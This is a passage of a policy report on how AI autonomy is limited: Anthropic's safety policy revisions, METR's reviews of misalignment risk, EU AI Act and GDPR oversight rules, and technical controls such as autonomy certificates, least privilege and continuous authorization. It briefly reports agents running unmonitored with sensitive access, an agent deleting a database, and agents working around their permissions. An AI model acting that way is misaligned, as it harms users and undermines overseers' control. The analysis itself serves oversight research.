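There is no public sign that any of these bodies stopped or delayed a revision, though they may have rejected proposals in private. Anthropic's policy has gone through nine versions in under three years, five of them between February and July 2026. The trustees gained their clearest new powers in April 2026, two months after the pause promise was removed. They can now request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs their approval for the reviewers it picks, but they still can't veto a change to the policy.

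Published changelogs let outsiders check how a company describes changes to its commitments. When OpenAI published one in April 2025, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher there, pointed out that it did not mention that the company had dropped a commitment to test specially trained versions of its models.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic has let METR examine several of its Risk Reports. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed whether Anthropic's models might pursue harmful goals of their own when the stakes were high. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it asked only for small changes, which did not alter the conclusions.

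Anthropic had rated this risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Jurkovic and colleagues thought "low" was probably right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, but they called Anthropic's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Material missing from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

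METR could only publish that opinion, while a regulator who held it could have demanded better evidence before Anthropic released another model. METR's reviews have still led to smaller corrections. In a review of the previous report, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR considered the report's evidence inadequate but agreed with its conclusion because of other evidence, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

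In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The first result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on internal data and staff interviews. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, but METR was free to disclose the removal. The public therefore got a better-informed assessment than before but could check less of the reasoning behind it.

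In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued in September that it is not. METR has about 35 employees, uses AI models for free from the companies it studies, and shares a building with some of their staff. Anthropic can also withdraw METR's access. Some of this criticism is harsh, since METR has repeatedly published conclusions that embarrass Anthropic, but the point about access is correct, and METR's independence has so far depended on Anthropic tolerating criticism.

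### The case for rewriting

The companies have a serious argument for rewriting their commitments. In 2023 nobody knew how to measure whether a model could do AI research or help make a weapon, so the first thresholds were guesses, and a company that kept to them would sometimes block harmless models or miss dangerous ones. One early rule required Anthropic's tests to leave a safety margin for a sixfold increase in scale, but the company later admitted that its methods could not predict that far ahead. By August 2026 its best tests of research ability had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models.

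The second part of the defence is that one company pausing alone may not reduce the risk. For example, continuing without adequate safeguards might add two percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe, while losing the lead to a less careful rival might add three. If pausing avoids the first risk but brings a 50% chance of losing the lead, it removes two points and adds 1.5 on average, so the overall risk falls. If the chance is 80%, pausing adds 2.4 points and the overall risk rises. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also argues that a careful company can raise standards across the industry, and that it has far more influence if it is among the leaders.

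The argument is sound, but the numbers are invented, and a real company would have to estimate its own. The company also earns more by continuing, which gives it a reason to overestimate its rivals' recklessness and its own good influence. The same argument would justify every other developer in continuing. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, So8res (2026) replies that anyone who builds such technology for these reasons has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to require it.

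A promise to pause if the other leading developers also pause would answer much of the objection about rivals. In September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow down and suggested that outside evaluators verify that companies were doing so. That is closer to a precommitment than the condition in version 3.0, which depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe.

### What a good-faith revision looks like from outside

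Outsiders may not be able to tell from a revision alone whether a company found its old threshold mistaken or merely inconvenient, but the timing gives some evidence. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer had to protect its models against sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees trying to steal them, and called the revision minor. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. Critics concluded that Anthropic had lowered the requirement because it could not meet it. The company may instead have discovered, while preparing to apply the standard, that the original requirement was unrealistic.

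In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after its policy's three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, saying that rushing made the tests worse. That reason is plausible, and the company reported the lapse itself, but the change also resembles the normalization of deviance that Vaughan described at NASA. Other revisions made the policy stricter, such as the threshold Anthropic added in March 2025 for models that could help state weapons programmes.

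Companies could make good faith easier to recognise by publishing a proposed revision, and the test results that prompted it, some weeks before adopting it. The FDA's predetermined change control plans for medical devices are stricter than this.

### Commitments kept at a cost

The best example of a kept commitment is the safeguards Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4. The company could not rule out that the model had reached its threshold for helping with biological weapons, so it added classifiers that block dangerous answers and tightened security around the model. It did so even though the classifiers use computing power and sometimes refuse legitimate scientists, and even though it could have argued that the evidence was too weak to require the safeguards. However, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had failed to notice a gap in one classifier for eleven months, as ai.rud.is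 reported.

Amodei has listed other costly decisions, including a delay to the Mythos model, support for state AI laws and the refusal to lift two restrictions for the Pentagon. Mowshowitz agrees that they were costly but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. Most of them also did not involve keeping an earlier promise. The Pentagon restrictions are an exception, since Anthropic had written them into its terms before the dispute.

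Anthropic's promise to pause training was never tested in this way. It lasted nearly two and a half years, and Anthropic is not publicly known to have paused training because of it during that time.

### The five questions

The companies can change all these commitments without any outsider's agreement. Anthropic needs its board's approval to do so, and its trustees can influence who sits on the board.

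Before its 2026 rewrite, Anthropic's policy required the company to pause development if a model reached a threshold before its safeguards were ready. Development now continues unless Anthropic's leaders conclude that the company is ahead of other developers and that the danger is significant.

Classifiers and security controls put some of the promises about biological weapons into practice. Nothing comparable enforces the thresholds for AI research, which depend on the company's estimate of its own progress.

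Outsiders learn of most breaches only if the company reports them. Anthropic reports some. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists the incidents in the company's August report, including agents that ran unmonitored and unrestricted with access to sensitive resources. Employees can also report suspected violations of the policy internally.

Breaking or dropping a promise has mostly just damaged the companies' reputations somewhat. In November 2026, shortly before Anthropic's planned public share sale, Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced a coalition's statement attacking the company's image as a safe developer. Legal penalties could matter more, now that California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. To comply, Anthropic wrote a second document alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Calvin calls this document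 weaker and says it has no binding provisions on the company's internal use of its models. Amodei defends it as necessary for flexibility.

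## Current laws and proposals for limiting AI autonomy

Unlike the safety policies that AI companies write and can revise themselves, a statute can be changed only by legislators. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of AI systems in sensitive uses and places duties on anyone who repurposes a system for such a use. These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days before that date postponed them until December 2027 at the earliest.

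An older EU law on personal data restricts decisions made without human involvement. Researchers have also proposed limits designed for AI agents, including certificates that cap an agent's autonomy and permissions that shrink when the evidence behind them weakens.

### What the AI Act asks of a human overseer

The Act's strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems. Some of these are safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices. Others are used in fields the Act lists, including recruitment, credit scoring, welfare benefits and policing. Systems used only for military or national security purposes are exempt, so the Act would not cover a European version of Maven.

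*Article 14* of the EU AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The provider is usually the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to override the output, stop the system, and remain aware that people tend to trust machines too much. The organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

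For systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But EU or national law can exempt police, border and immigration authorities from this rule if it would be disproportionate.

Article 14 would clearly prohibit an arrangement like Australia's aged care tool, which assessors can't override. It may do less about inattentive overseers, such as the testers who approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. A regulator could argue that such oversight isn't "effective", but the article doesn't specify how many errors an overseer has to catch.

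The rule would not cover several systems described in earlier sections. Article 14 doesn't generally apply to coding agents, because writing software is not a listed use. Reclaiming welfare benefits is a listed use, but the Act's definition of AI probably excludes a fixed formula like Robodebt's.

### When a customer-service chatbot screens job applicants

Suppose a furniture retailer buys a chatbot to answer questions about deliveries, which is not a high-risk use. Its personnel department then asks the chatbot to rank 400 job applications.

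The EU AI Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, so the same software can become high-risk when a company starts using it to rank job applicants. The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if they profile people, and ranking applicants by their personal details almost certainly counts as profiling. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company that changes a system's intended purpose and so makes it high-risk becomes its provider.

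Once the duties apply, the retailer would have to manage the system's risks, document how it works, test its accuracy and make human oversight possible. It would also have to register the system in an EU database and formally check it against the Act's requirements. For recruitment systems, the provider does this check itself.

The chatbot's original supplier would no longer be the provider of that system, but it would have to give the retailer documentation, describe known failures and allow access for testing. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* says the supplier has none of these duties if it expressly specified that its system should not be changed into a high-risk one. Suppliers can easily add that term to their contracts, so many probably will. The retailer could then be responsible for a model it has no means of examining. That should deter a careful company,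 but a careless one could go ahead because the chatbot can still rank applicants if the paperwork hasn't been done.

Article 25 works best when a system has an obvious purpose. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, warns that the intended purpose of general-purpose AI and agents can be hard to determine. An employee might ask an office agent to summarise ten job applications on Monday and to pick the best three on Friday. With the second request, the company may have become a provider without anybody noticing. This closely resembles function creep in Koops's sense, though Article 25 at least makes someone responsible for it.

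The article also covers anyone who substantially modifies a system that is already high-risk. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance with the Act or changes the assessed purpose. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider specified in advance don't count as substantial, much as under the FDA's change control plans.

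These rules cover new purposes and some technical changes, but an AI system's authority can also grow when people check its work less. If the retailer halves the time its overseer has for each applicant, the software and its purpose stay the same, so only the general duty to provide effective oversight would apply.

### The postponement and its grandfather clause

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. It delayed the duties for high-risk AI from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

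The main reasons were that technical standards weren't ready and many countries had been slow to set up their authorities. A company that follows the official standards can presume it complies with the corresponding parts of the Act. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard, on quality management, by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline it has since updated.

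It was reasonable to delay enforcing duties that companies didn't yet know how to meet. But the new dates apply even if the standards aren't ready, so the same problem could return in 2027. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only given itself more time.

By this report's standard, the duties are untested, because no company has yet had to choose between obeying them and doing something it wanted to do. The EU changed their starting date, but it did so openly, through its normal legislative procedure.

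Even after the duties begin, a grandfather clause will exempt high-risk systems already on the market until their design changes significantly. A supplier that has sold a single unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling identical units under the exemption. A retailer that starts ranking applicants in November 2027 could therefore apparently continue without the new duties, while a competitor that starts in January 2028 would have to meet them all. The clause also gives companies a reason to release systems early and then avoid major improvements, even ones that would make the systems safer.

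Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but the exemption for other systems has no end date. By comparison, the grandfather clause in Section 702 let surveillance continue for only nine months.

### Data protection and decisions made without a person

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Under its purpose limitation rule, an organisation that wants to reuse personal data must consider how closely the old and new purposes are linked and what people expected when they gave the data. It must also consider how sensitive the data are, how the reuse could affect people, and what safeguards exist.

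For example, the furniture retailer might find that some applicants had complained to its chatbot about late deliveries, and use those conversations to help rank them. This would almost certainly be incompatible with the original purpose, because customers don't expect a complaint about a sofa to affect a job application. But the retailer is the first to judge whether the reuse is compatible, and applicants may never learn of it. National law can also authorise reuse for aims such as prosecuting crime, which is why Germany needed an explicit ban to prevent police from accessing Toll Collect's records.

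Article 22 of the GDPR generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. When an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person can demand human review and contest the result. Unlike the AI Act, Article 22 applies to simple formulas as well as AI, so it would probably have covered a European Robodebt.

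The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted the word "decision" broadly in December 2023. A lender in Germany had refused a woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave it a score predicting whether she would repay. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and the lender made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the rule on automated decisions would not have covered the agency, and the lender could not have explained a score it hadn't calculated.

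This ruling treats a recommendation as a decision when the person receiving it almost always follows it. If the retailer's manager interviews the chatbot's top ten applicants and never looks at the other 390, the ranking has probably decided those 390 applications, even if the manager signs the rejections. Europe's data protection authorities said in 2018 guidelines that human involvement must be meaningful and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. It's still unclear how often a manager would have to disagree with the ranking to show that their involvement is meaningful.

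In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 of the GDPR. The new wording would let organisations use the exception for decisions necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. At present, one of 400 applicants can argue that automation wasn't necessary because somebody could have read all the applications, but the amendment would remove much of that argument. Applicants could still get human review, but only by asking for it. Robodebt showed how few people may respond when the burden is on them.

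### Autonomy levels and certificates

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Feng, McDonald and Zhang argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its abilities. For example, a very capable agent can ask the user before each step, and one that can only use a calculator might run all day unsupervised. They define five levels of autonomy by the user's role.

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
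|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Directs the work and asks the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares planning and tasks, and can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent leads |
| 4 | Approver | Responds only when the agent is stuck or needs consent |
| 5 | Observer | Watches, and can only switch the agent off |

"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" proposes that an outside body, such as a government institute or a nonprofit, issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", or evidence that it will not exceed a given level. The body would then run its own tests and either issue the certificate or ask for changes. Each certificate would cover one combination of model, tools and operating environment. A developer that added a tool for editing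 databases, for example, would have to apply again, though a minor update could get a faster review.

To measure autonomy, a tester first gives the agent tasks to do without human help. If it fails too many, the tester repeats them with a user who can only grant approvals, then with one who can also give advice, and so on until the agent reaches a chosen pass mark. The agent's level depends on the least help it needs to pass.

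Feng and colleagues present no trial of the certificates, and the levels omit some important differences. A level 4 agent asks for approval, but its user may approve everything without reading it, as they acknowledge. They also allow the "user" to be another AI system, so a subordinate agent could hold a level 4 certificate even if only software ever approved its actions. To limit delegated authority as this report defines it, a certificate would have to specify which approvals must come from a person.

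### Least privilege

A certificate describes how an agent should behave, while the principle of least privilege limits the agent's access to what its current task needs. In a companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe how to apply this principle. The Consensus is a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries.

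Suppose a company asks an agent to fix a bug in its website. The developer's software gives the agent permission to edit the relevant files and run tests, and this permission ends when the task does. The company decides which further actions need new approval, such as changing the live website. A cloud provider runs the agent in an isolated environment with restricted access to files and the network. If the agent tries to open the customer database, a check stops it before it gets access.

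An agent needs both file and network restrictions. With unlimited network access, it could send out any secret it can read, and if it can change system files, it might remove its own network restrictions.

Bengio and colleagues found that government bodies in Singapore, the United States and China all recommend some form of least privilege, and that companies such as OpenAI, Google and Alibaba have published designs for it. These recommendations and designs are good evidence that experts agree and that least privilege is practical, but they don't measure how much harm it prevents. The Kiro outage and the nine-second database deletion are more direct evidence, because each agent had more access than its task needed.

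The weakness is in defining the task, since an instruction to "keep the website running" could justify access to almost everything. An agent can also pursue a legitimate goal through workarounds that its original permission never covered. *When One Task Becomes Another* (Soto, 2026) proposes requiring a system outside the agent to authorise it again whenever the task materially changes. That system would still have to recognise the change. The same difficulty arises under Article 25 when an office agent moves from summarising applications to choosing between them.

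### Continuous authorization

Least privilege gives an agent only the permissions its task requires. Continuous authorization also adjusts those permissions when the evidence that the agent is safe no longer applies. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a version in which the agent's authority can shrink and recover but never exceed a limit set by the people responsible for the agent.

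For example, the owner of a trading agent might set a ceiling of $50,000 per order. If tests show that the agent trades reliably when prices move by no more than 3% a day, it may use the full $50,000 in those conditions without asking anyone. If prices then start moving by 8% a day, the test results are still valid but don't cover the new conditions, so the control system lowers the limit to $5,000 and requires a person to approve each order. The limit can return to $50,000 if the owner later tests the agent successfully in volatile markets, but raising it to $60,000 would require the owner to change the ceiling.

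The system also has to handle orders already waiting when the agent's limit changes. Each version of the agent's authority has a number, and every approved order is marked with the version number current at approval. If the agent queues a $40,000 order under version 41 and its limit is then lowered, the current version becomes 42. The gateway to the broker rejects the old order, and the agent has to request permission again under the new limit.

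Shajari built a prototype and tested it in simulated trading scenarios, including reducing and restoring the agent's authority and rejecting outdated orders. The tests show that the mechanism can work in one program connected to a simulated broker, but Shajari acknowledges that they don't show it would prevent harm in a real market or another field.

The approach also depends on someone having listed the right assumptions. If nobody recorded that the tests assumed accurate price data, corrupted data won't reduce the agent's authority. The approach depends on speed too, which Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, suggests measuring as "invalidation latency", roughly the time between an assumption failing and the approval that relied on it lapsing. Even a one-minute delay would have been too long to stop the agent that deleted a database in nine seconds.

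### The five questions

| Limit | Who can change it? | What if nobody acts? | What enforces it besides words? | Who finds out? | What does crossing it cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act's high-risk duties | EU legislators; the Commission can amend the list of uses | They start in December 2027, but older systems stay exempt | Override and stop controls, and automatic logs | The provider first, then regulators | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
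| GDPR's purpose limitation and Article 22 | EU legislators | The rules apply, but people must request human review | Very little | Affected people, if they ask for their data | Up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, plus compensation |
| Autonomy certificates | The certifying body | The certificate stays valid until the agent or its surroundings change | Nothing in the certificate itself | The certifier, if the developer reports a change | Loss of the certificate |
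| Least privilege | Whoever controls the agent's access | The agent gets no further access | Missing credentials and isolation | Administrators, from blocked attempts | The attempt fails |
| Continuous authorization | Whoever sets the ceiling and the policy | Authority shrinks when evidence stops applying | A gateway that rejects actions | The operator, from its records | The attempt fails |

For larger companies, each fine can reach whichever of the two amounts is higher.

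The laws restrain companies, while the technical proposals restrain the agents themselves. A fine can deter a company from giving its system more authority, but it can't stop an agent in the middle of a task. Least privilege and continuous authorization can, but the company that runs these controls can also grant broader access or raise the ceiling on an agent's authority whenever it likes. A law could require companies to set a ceiling for agents in risky uses, record who raised it and why, and show those records to a regulator.

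### Fixed limits and scheduled renewal

Any fixed limit may become obsolete as AI improves. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no chapter on general-purpose models, so legislators had to add one before passing the Act. A limit can also become too weak, as manual approval of commands did once developers stopped reading the approval prompts.

This is a good reason to update limits, but it doesn't justify letting authority grow unnoticed. Under scheduled renewal, each permission expires on a set date, and extending it requires new evidence and a new approval. A better system can then gain more authority, but only if people decide to give it.

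Renewal can also follow an event. Feng and colleagues would require a new certificate when an agent's tools or surroundings change, and Shajari's system reassesses authority when evidence stops applying. These triggers prompt a review sooner than a fixed schedule would, which matters because people's use of coding agents can change a great deal within a year. But scheduled reviews can catch problems that the triggers miss, such as reviewers who gradually stop paying attention while the agent stays the same.

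The length of a time limit matters less than what happens by default when it expires. The Commission's power to amend the AI Act's list of high-risk uses lasts five years but renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects, so the deadline can pass without any review. The Act is stricter about the certificates that outside assessors issue for some high-risk systems, which last at most four or five years and need a reassessment before any extension. Recruitment systems don't need such a certificate, and their providers' own assessments have no expiry date.

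Renewal also carries risks, because an AI developer could use each renewal to ask for broader powers for its agent, much as the 2024 renewal of Section 702 added new powers. Customers who already depend on the agent would have a strong interest in agreeing. Comparing each request with the agent's original powers would make that growth easier to see.

Renewal could also cause approval fatigue. A company with a thousand agents, each needing a yearly permit, would face about four decisions every working day. Nearly all would be harmless, and managers might soon approve them as automatically as developers approve commands. Scheduled renewal therefore works better for a few consequential powers, such as spending money, deleting records or deciding who gets a job, with technical limits for the routine ones.
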